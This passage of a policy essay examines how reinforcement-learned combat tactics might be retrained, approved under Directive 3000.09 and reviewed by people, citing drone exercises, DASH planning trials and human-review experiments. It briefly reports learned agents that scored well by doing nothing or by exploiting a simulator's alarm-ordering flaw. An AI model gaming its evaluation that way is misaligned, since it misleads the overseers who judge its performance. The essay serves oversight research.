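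*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a single Swedish drone that chose a target and bombed it with the help of a map drawn by a person. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian forces had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations, typically with three drones. The drones set the timing of their strikes among themselves. This is good evidence of coordination in combat but not of learned tactics, because a simple written rule for taking turns could produce the same behaviour.

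Armed forces have good reason to keep a successful learned tactic secret, so one may exist even though no case has been confirmed. Until one is, nobody outside the armed forces can compare learned tactics with human ones in war.

### A Ukrainian drone unit against an American brigade

A 2026 exercise in Germany showed how far tactics learned in war can get ahead of those of an army that has not fought the same war. The U.S. Army's 3rd Brigade of the 1st Cavalry Division, with 3,500 soldiers, tanks and other armoured vehicles, had to attack a resident American unit that plays the enemy. A Ukrainian drone unit, 412 Nemesis, reinforced the defenders. *Ukrainian drone regiment ‘decimates’ 3,500-strong U.S. armored brigade combat team*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes the exercise.

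The American vehicles raised dust as they moved, which made them easy for the Ukrainians' reconnaissance drones to spot. Other drones then dropped simulated bombs on the vehicles or flew into them. The brigade had electronic warfare and counter-drone troops, but it lost so many vehicles that the organisers repeatedly had to return them to the exercise.

The Ukrainian crews had learned these tactics without reinforcement learning, over several years of real engagements in which crews that kept using a failed method risked being killed. The U.S. Army had published a new counter-drone manual three years before the exercise, so a lack of written doctrine does not fully explain the brigade's trouble. The brigade may have lacked practice or enough suitable equipment, or the manual may already have been out of date.

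The result probably overstates the gap. Organisers design these exercises to defeat visiting units so that those units learn something, and the resident unit knows the ground well. The same defenders were also never tested without the Ukrainians. A useful follow-up would be to have 412 Nemesis teach another brigade for a week and then repeat the attack. If that brigade's losses fell sharply, direct teaching would have closed part of the gap long before a new manual could appear.

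### Chinese writing and experiments

Chinese military writers have been interested in machine-speed combat for about a decade. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the American researcher Elsa Kania described how the Go program AlphaGo's victories caught their attention because Go seemed to require the kind of planning that commanders do. Some of these writers expected that people would eventually be unable to keep up with combat between machines.

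Published experiments are narrower than these expectations. In June 2021 the state-run newspaper Global Times reported that an AI opponent had shot down Fang Guoyu, a prize-winning fighter pilot, in a simulator. Fang said the AI had been easy to beat at first but had improved by learning from each engagement. The report gives no series of results, so it is much weaker evidence than the AlphaDogfight Trials.

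The South China Morning Post reported a real flight in March 2023 in which researchers at a Chinese aerodynamics centre flew two small uncrewed aircraft against each other, one controlled by an AI and the other by a person on the ground. The AI won in about 90 seconds. A pilot on the ground has a poorer view than one in a cockpit, and one fight between two aircraft cannot show whether an agent could coordinate a formation.

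In June 2024 the same newspaper described an "AI commander" at China's National Defence University, which holds top command in computer wargames that involve all branches of the armed forces. The researchers designed it to imitate the experience and temperament of human commanders and kept it inside the laboratory. An agent that imitates people may be useful for exercises, but it is less likely than a self-play agent to find tactics that people have missed.

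China has not fought a major war since 1979, so simulation is an obvious way for its forces to gain experience. For the same reason, they have little recent combat data of their own to help them find the simulator's mistakes. They can study the war in Ukraine, but its weapons and terrain differ from those of, for example, a naval war over Taiwan.

### Directive 3000.09 and retrained weapons

Whether an American commander may use a newly trained policy depends partly on who chooses the targets. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public text of Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human action once switched on. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

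Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against objects such as incoming missiles. Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review. An agent such as Centaur, which chose the Gripen's manoeuvres and cued the pilot to fire, would probably count as semi-autonomous if the pilot also selected the targets. An American team could then change the agent's learned manoeuvres without new approval from the three officials, though it would still have to test them.

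For an autonomous weapon that already has approval, a new review is necessary if any of five things changes enough to fall outside the earlier approval:

- the system's algorithms
- its missions
- the environments in which it operates
- its targets
- the countermeasures its developers expect from the enemy

It is unclear how this applies to retraining, which may change every number inside the network while leaving its design and learning algorithm the same. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether the result is the same algorithm or a substantially different one. The last item may matter more in practice, because developers will often retrain a policy in response to an enemy countermeasure. If the original approval covered a wide range of countermeasures, it could also cover many retrained versions.

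After a weapon's first operational tests, developers must check that any further change has not weakened its critical safety features. They should use automated tools such as simulation wherever feasible, and look for new *operating states*, a term that covers any description of the system's status. The Pentagon's testing office can order extra tests for each new state. If the ways the system moves between states have changed, the office can order new operational tests of the whole system.

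A test that checks only a drone's list of states could miss a change in tactics. Suppose the states are "search", "approach" and "attack". A retrained policy might use the same three in the same order but approach over a village instead of a forest, and the test would find nothing new. However, developers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior" and test against enemies who adapt. A careful tester could examine the new route under either requirement.

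Under the directive, developers must show before fielding a system that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and tests of AI systems must confirm that their algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Doing enough testing after each retraining is difficult. To be 95 per cent confident that a dangerous behaviour occurs in fewer than one engagement in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 engagements in which it never occurs. At the rate of the X-62A's test flights, 3,000 engagements would take almost 12 years, even with ten per flight.

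Developers who retrain often therefore have to rely on simulated tests, preferably in a different simulator from the one used for training. They could then use the few real flights to check the simulators instead of trying to prove each new policy safe.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending, and no new text seems to have become public by early December.

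The update could settle whether software that directs other weapons counts as an autonomous weapon, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues it should. Under the present wording, officials might review each drone in a swarm but not the learned policy that tells the drones where to go. If the swarm's tactics come from that policy, reviewing only the drones would miss the part most likely to change.

### The American programmes of 2026

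The Pentagon's leaders want to shorten all these cycles. On 9 January the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, issued an AI strategy built around the phrase "speed wins". The department ordered officials to measure how quickly they field AI, and to give operators AI and collect feedback "within days not years". It also said that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

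Two of the strategy's seven priority projects directly concern tactics. Swarm Forge brings combat units and technology companies together to discover, test and spread new ways of fighting with and against AI. Ender's Foundry is meant to speed up military simulation and the exchange of lessons between simulators and operations. Together they could supply most of what reinforcement learning needs, since Swarm Forge could collect evidence from the field and Ender's Foundry could use it to improve simulators. The strategy does not mention reinforcement learning, though, so the projects may concentrate on other methods.

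The strategy set a six-month deadline for the first demonstrations. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed it and had made no statement about the projects' progress. There is no public evidence yet that the projects have shortened the time from a battlefield lesson to a new tactic, though that does not mean they have failed.

On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to spread drones and other robots through all the services. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes Hegseth as saying that the lesson from Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", more than the need for any particular drone. The plan is to link operators with companies in short development cycles and move money and decisions closer to front-line units.

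The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a memo of 30 November, a commander must be nominated by 7 January and the command must reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. The department wants new legal authority from Congress, but under the memo Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not grant it. Even with strong backing from senior leaders, creating an organisation for fast adaptation will take a year.

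Purchasing rules are changing as well. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a memo meant to speed up approval of weapons that can stop drones. Faster approval may help brigades like the one in Germany sooner than any learned tactic would.

### When faster retraining helps

West, Keene and colleagues argue in *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability* that the side that adapts faster has the advantage, and the Excalibur's rapid decline in Ukraine supports them. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* goes further and argues that doctrine must change as quickly as practice, with exercises feeding directly into new playbooks and procedures. Scale AI sells AI to the military and would benefit from this, but the idea is reasonable. The Royal Navy's convoy wargamers did much the same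 in the Second World War.

Kane and Chaudhry agree that many barriers needed to go, but they argue that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it fields. They say the presidential memorandum makes reliable AI one of its four aims but gives no office the responsibility or funding to achieve it. *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026) quotes Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, who expects the new command to avoid oversight and deploy untested weapons.

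The January strategy makes this worry more concrete, because it lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Because Directive 3000.09 is a policy and not a law, ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends that Congress set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but a panel's approval does not make them law.

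A simple calculation shows how much speed could gain. Suppose the enemy changes tactics every T days, and a new policy reaches the front D days after each change. The share of time for which the policy is up to date is:

1 − D/T, or zero if D is larger than T

In the Excalibur example, T is six weeks, or 42 days. If a team needs two weeks to recognise and record the enemy's new tactic, one to correct the simulator, one to train the policy, and two to test and install it, D is also 42 days, and each policy is out of date on the day it arrives. If training took one day instead of seven, the policy would be up to date 14 per cent of the time. If training still took a week but the other steps took half as long, the figure would be 42 per cent, so in this example faster observation and testing help more than faster training.

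The formula assumes that each policy matches the enemy's latest tactic, which is the hardest part. In the earlier game of assault, flanking and defence, an equal mixture of the three earns zero on average against anyone. Suppose a team retrains every week to beat the tactic it expects next. It earns +1 when the simulator has the right tactic. When the simulator is wrong and the enemy is equally likely to use either of the other two, the team earns −0.5 on average. If p is the chance that the simulator is right, the average result is:

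p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.5p − 0.5

Retraining then beats the equal mixture whenever p is above one third, so even a rough prediction of the enemy's next move is useful. But an enemy who knows what the team trains against can choose the tactic that beats the new policy, so each wrong prediction loses a full point. The average score becomes 2p − 1, and retraining beats the unchanged mixture only if the simulator's prediction is correct more than half the time. Weekly updates could also give the enemy a regular pattern to study.

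Leaving a policy unchanged is also risky, unless it is already hard to exploit. If an armed force took two years to approve a single policy, its enemies would have that long to look for a weakness like the one found in KataGo.

A sensible compromise is to retrain often but install a new policy only when it passes a fixed set of tests. It would have to beat the old policy against recent enemy tactics kept out of training, do no worse than the old policy against older tactics, and perform well against an agent trained to exploit it. The force could keep the old policy on board and switch back if the new one did badly in its first engagements. Directive 3000.09 permits this, because a retrained policy that stays within an earlier approval needs new tests but not another senior review.

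## Studies of human review

A developer can retrain a policy in a week, but someone then has to decide whether to trust it, and there is little evidence on how well people do this. Researchers have measured how many faults gamers find in a learned agent, how often cadets accept bad advice, and how fast Air Force crews and software produce plans. No published experiment seems to have tested whether explanations help officers or pilots predict what a learned combat policy will do.

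### Why a policy is harder to review than a plan

A staff officer can read a written plan for one mission in an hour and ask its author why the reserve is behind the hill. A policy is harder to review in full because it has an action for every situation it could meet. Three blue squads and three red ones on a map of 100 hexagons, with no more than one squad in each, can stand in about 858 billion arrangements, even before counting damage, ammunition or time. A reviewer who checked one arrangement per second would need 27,000 years.

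The reviewer also has to infer the tactics from what the units do. If blue retreats in all 40 games, it may be luring the enemy into an ambush, avoiding losses, or exploiting an error in the simulator. These explanations all fit the games but predict different behaviour against an enemy who doesn't follow.

Before a policy is deployed, a reviewer can usually test it only in a simulator. After deployment, the reviewer can use recordings of real engagements to check whether enemies and equipment behaved as they did in the simulator. But there will be few recordings, and nobody can rerun an engagement to see what else the policy might have done.

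### Replays, fixed tests and rule checks

Watching replays is the simplest method, and it can reveal behavior that a score doesn't show. Basak, Zaroukian and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of Doctrine with Multi-agent RL for Military Engagements*, trained 40 models to fight small battles in StarCraft II. The researchers found that three of the models had learned to do nothing. These three lost almost no soldiers, so their results had at first looked like the best.

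Watching replays is a poor way to find rare behaviour. If a policy does something once in 1,000 battles, a reviewer who watches 100 ten-minute replays spends nearly 17 hours and has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it.

A fixed set of test scenarios is faster and allows a fair comparison between old and new policies, but it covers only the situations its designers thought of, and developers who see the results may gradually tune their policies to the test. The method in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) instead searches for failures, as MADRID does, and then learns readable rules that describe when the agent fails. A reviewer could read a few rules instead of watching hundreds of failures. The paper tested the method on two simple control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car up a hill, so it may work less well on battles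 with many units.

Reviewers can also write rules and have a program look for violations. *Beyond Value* (2022) applied this to an agent that played Tug-of-War, a StarCraft II game in which each side buys troops that march towards the enemy's bases. The agent plans by predicting how the game will continue. It won 80 to 90 per cent of its games against several other agents, but in one game it lost, a single check found violations in 26,540 of its 103,520 predictions, or about a quarter. The check revealed gaps in the agent's understanding of the game's rules that its good win rate had hidden.

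### Explaining decisions

Other methods try to show why an agent chose an action. One is *reward decomposition*, in which the agent keeps a separate prediction for each part of its reward. Suppose an agent flying a simulated fighter predicts that a left turn will earn 6 points for position and lose 2 for safety, and that a right turn will earn 1 for position and 2 for safety. It turns left because that total is higher, 4 against 3, and a pilot can see that it accepted some danger to get behind the enemy. Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Towards global explainability of artificial intelligence agent tactics in close air combat* to summarise an agent's preferences across many situations, and report that it identified strengths and weaknesses in the agent's tactics.

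An agent that plans ahead can also display its predictions as a tree of possible moves and replies. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021), five of the people who built a strategy-game agent examined such trees, mostly from games it had lost. They found serious errors in its predictions about basic rules, such as the rule that a damaged base cannot recover. Many combat policies, including those trained with ordinary PPO, choose actions without making such predictions, so a reviewer would have no tree to inspect.

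In *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Wai, Geng and colleagues (2024) extracted readable strategies from the policies learned by teams of agents and asked people how understandable those strategies were. A clear summary can still be wrong. For example, "retreat when outnumbered" might match 95 per cent of a policy's decisions but miss the 5 per cent that decide battles.

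A better test of an explanation is whether people who have seen it can predict what the agent will do. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) used this test with a StarCraft II agent. Participants watched the agent play, with or without explanations, and then predicted what it would do next. The researchers measured trust separately, which is important because an explanation that makes people trust a bad agent does harm.

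Participants in such studies are rarely soldiers. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) recruited 70 people online to find the causes of an agent's failures, in sessions with a median length of 21 minutes. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) used a military mission-planning task but assumed no relevant experience. *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics* (Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues, 2025) reviews explanation methods for simulated air combat and argues that a lack of explainability is holding back military use. A direct experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show pilots 20 new situations, give explanations to half the pilots, and count how often each group predicts the agent's next manoeuvre.

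### After-action review

The U.S. Army developed the after-action review to help soldiers learn from training. A facilitator leads the group through what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and what to do differently. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) adapted the review for learned agents in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* and tested it in a controlled experiment. Their experiment is the best evidence available on how many faults a reviewer will find.

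The researchers recruited 65 people who had played strategy games but had never studied AI. After a tutorial of 30 to 40 minutes, everyone watched the same Tug-of-War game and examined the same tree explanations of two of the agent's decisions. The trees contained ten known bugs, based on errors the agent had made. Half the participants, chosen at random, followed the review process and answered its questions about each decision. The others could search however they liked.

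| | With the review process | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten bugs found | 23% | 8% |
| Precision (how many reports were real bugs) | 18% | 12% |

People who used the process found nearly three times as many bugs as those who didn't, and were more often right. But the average reviewer missed more than three quarters of the bugs, even though the researchers had exaggerated those that were too small to notice easily. Most of the problems people reported were not among the known bugs.

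Human review was also slow. Participants had 10 to 40 minutes for each decision, so a full review of a game with 40 decisions would take 7 to 27 hours. If each reviewer had an independent 23 per cent chance of finding any given bug, ten reviewers would together find about 93 per cent of the bugs. In practice they would find fewer, because some bugs are hard for everyone to find.

Reviewers can save time by choosing carefully which decisions to examine. *Why did my AI Agent Lose?* extends the review process to three levels, so that a reviewer can start with whole games, move to suspicious decisions and open detailed explanations only for those. The paper demonstrates this through a worked example with a StarCraft II agent.

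### The DASH trials

The US Air Force has run the largest public tests of people working with machine-generated plans. In its DASH trials (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), software teams build planning tools in about two weeks, and military crews solve similar problems with and without the tools. The first trial took place in Las Vegas in April 2025 with American and Canadian crews, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025).

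| Trial | People alone | Software, or people using it | Quality of the software's plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Not given | Seven times faster | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Similar to people's overall; one tool 70% valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable | Under a minute | Best tool 97% viable |
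| MASH, May 2026 | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in that time | No figures yet |

The errors in DASH 2 were hard to spot. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, who gives the example of a tool picking a weapon with an infrared sensor when the weather is cloudy. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that subtle errors like this take more expertise to correct. But they may be quick to fix in the software. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that one change to an algorithm would have raised a tool's validity from 70 per cent to more than 90.

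Checking takes up much of the time the software saves. If an officer needed one minute to check each of the ten plans from DASH 2, producing and checking them would take just over ten minutes instead of eight seconds. That is still better than three plans in 16 minutes, but far short of the 400-fold speed advantage officials described. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At a minute per solution, checking one company's output would take more than 100 hours.

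DASH 3 had the most striking result. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports 97 per cent for the best tool and 48 per cent for people. This compares the best of several tools with the typical crew; a comparison with the best crew would be fairer. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) gives other reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the crews under stress, and one participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the briefing data so that its software could read it. Producing these options is also only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

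People who produce unworkable plans half the time under pressure may also miss errors in a machine's plans. DASH 3's published results do not include how many errors they caught. Henley said trust rose during the trial, and one lieutenant called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. That comment doesn't show whether people trusted the right plans.

Later trials have added little evidence about errors. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools from different companies in a trial called MASH, and it was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* described the trial. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a Space Force officer led the crew in the most recent trial and that researchers collected data on workload, but it gives no error rates. None of these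 accounts mentions reinforcement learning. The DASH trials are therefore evidence about reviewing single plans, which should be easier than reviewing a policy.

### Limiting what an agent can learn

Developers can reduce reviewers' work by limiting what an agent learns. Black and Darken's hybrid, for example, learns only where to send its units, and a reviewer can read the scripts that do the rest. Basak and colleagues tried using doctrine instead, in an approach they call MARDOC.

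Their battles had eight soldiers a side on a StarCraft II map with two hills. Blue learned for a million steps against the game's built-in opponent, earning 10 points for each enemy killed and 200 for winning. The doctrine was the single envelopment, in which one force holds the enemy's attention from the front while another moves round to attack from the side or rear. Sensors on the map alerted red when blue entered certain areas. The researchers trained ten models under each of four arrangements:

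| Arrangement | Red reacts to | Average win rate | Average blue losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight soldiers start together and learn everything | The team it detects | 70% | 2.4 |
| Two teams of four start apart, then learn everything | The team it detects | 91% | 2.1 |
| Two teams of four start apart, then learn everything | Both teams | 100% | 1.8 |
| Two teams follow a scripted envelopment, then learn to fight | The team it detects | 92.5% | 2.8 |

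The average for unguided learning includes the three models that did nothing. If those three lost no soldiers, the other seven lost about 3.4 each on average, more than the average under any of the guided arrangements.

The benefit of doctrine is less certain than it appears from the win rates. The arrangement that won every battle also changed how red behaved, so it can't be compared fairly with unguided learning. Where red followed the same rule, three of the ten unguided models and four of the 20 guided ones failed to reach a perfect win rate, a difference that could easily be chance. The unguided failures were severe, however, with win rates of 20 per cent or less. Doctrine didn't speed up learning, since the unguided models that succeeded reached their best win rate sooner than the guided ones did.

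The guided models were similar to one another, which is the more useful result for a reviewer. When the teams started apart, 17 of the 20 models learned the same tactic, in which one team retreated to draw red past a hill, where the other team was waiting in ambush. A reviewer who understood one of these models would have a good idea of what to look for in the next. The tactic differed slightly from the envelopment in the manual, so light guidance left some room for invention. The scripted approach left less room, because blue could not discover a better route.

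The best unguided model found a different trick. Red's program responded to alarms in the order they arrived, so blue moved the soldiers red was chasing to the rear and shot at red as it followed. An army would lose nothing by missing this tactic, since a real enemy does not respond to alarms in strict order. But the experiment was too small to show how much an army generally loses by guiding its agents. Training was short and red never learned, so an unguided agent had little chance to find a valuable tactic that doctrine lacks. A better test would train both kinds of agent for much longer against learning opponents, then check whether the unguided agents won with any tactic that the guided ones never found.

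### A queue of policies

Suppose developers finish one new policy at the start of every week, and one team needs six weeks to review each. After half a year the developers have produced 26 policies and the team has reviewed four. If it works through them in order, the fourth is already 21 weeks old when the review ends. These figures are illustrative, but they allow a comparison of the remedies:

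| Arrangement | Reviewed after 26 weeks | Not yet reviewed | Age of the last policy reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reviews, in order | 4 | 22 | 21 weeks |
| Full reviews, always of the newest policy | 4 | 22 | 6 weeks |
| One policy released every six weeks | 4 | 1 | 6 weeks |
| One full review, then two weeks for each set of changes | 11 | 15 | 16 weeks |
| One full review, then one week for each set of changes | 21 | 5 | 6 weeks |
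| Six teams doing full reviews | 21 | 5 | 6 weeks |

Releasing fewer policies removes the backlog without extra reviewers. It does not have to slow training, because developers can keep retraining every week and submit only their best policy. But the approved policy is still six weeks old, and Russia took six weeks to counter the Excalibur shell in Ukraine.

Reviewing only the changes saves the most work if the team can do it within a week. An officer can easily compare two versions of a written plan line by line, but reviewers of a retrained network have to compare its behaviour with that of the old one. They could give both policies the same 10,000 recorded situations and examine the 300 in which the policies choose differently. Some of the recorded situations should come from the new policy's games, because it may reach positions that the old one never did.

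Small changes also add up, so the policy in week 26 may have little in common with the one that received the full review, even if every weekly change looked harmless. A second full review during the half-year would guard against this and cut the total from 21 to 16. No kind of review can rule out a hidden weakness like KataGo's, so some of the time should go to training attackers.

### Where human judgement should sit

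One position is that a person should approve each important action. Claude told The War Zone that even with extensive automation, a human must at some point "decide this is the right thing to do". A person can do this for a strike that takes minutes to plan, but not for every movement in a fast engagement. If ten units each choose an action once a second, they make 600 choices a minute, while an officer who spends ten seconds on each can approve six. The officer would have to limit approval to the rarer decisions, such as when to fire.

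Approval is also useful only if people reject bad advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested this in *What is Human in Judgment?* with 236 West Point cadets and 702 young members of the public from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then usually received a randomly right or wrong recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

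In the easier trials, when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8 per cent of the time and the public 18 per cent. Kahn and colleagues also report 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, which are shares of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the practice task and took part three years after the public. The statistical estimate adjusts for practice scores but can't adjust for everything that changed in those years.

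The researchers also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 per cent of trials, but the published counts suggest that this figure is inflated. It comes from 229 recorded rejections in 516 trials, which is roughly the number of all easy trials with AI advice. The advice should have been correct in only about half of those trials, so if all 229 were real rejections, cadets rejected correct advice almost nine times in ten. More probably, the count includes cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

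Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent of the time, compared with 4.6). Trusting a tested adviser more is reasonable, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to the accuracy of the advice. Officers who approve individual actions will probably rely on an earlier review in the same way, so a mistake in that review could make them less careful.

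A second position is that people should approve each policy and then let it act. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) describe how human authority moves in this direction as autonomy increases, from making decisions to supervising them and finally to designing and authorising the system. They warn that this spreads responsibility among designers, commanders and operators, and that a force short of time may be tempted to skip continued evaluation. They want people to keep checking systems against real conditions after approval. This adds to the reviewers' work, since the same team may have to examine field recordings as well as next week's policy.

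The remaining option is to set limits beforehand, for example on where a drone may fly, what it may attack and when it must return. Software outside the learned policy can enforce these limits, so engineers can test that software once and keep it when the policy changes. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement but does not specify any one of these arrangements, and a force could combine them.

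Limits work best when the system can reliably measure whether it is within them. A drone with a working position sensor can stay out of a marked village, but a rule against firing near civilians depends on the drone's ability to recognise them. Limits don't make a policy fight well, but reviewers would no longer need to check every new policy for routes over the village and could spend more of their six weeks on whether its tactics work.
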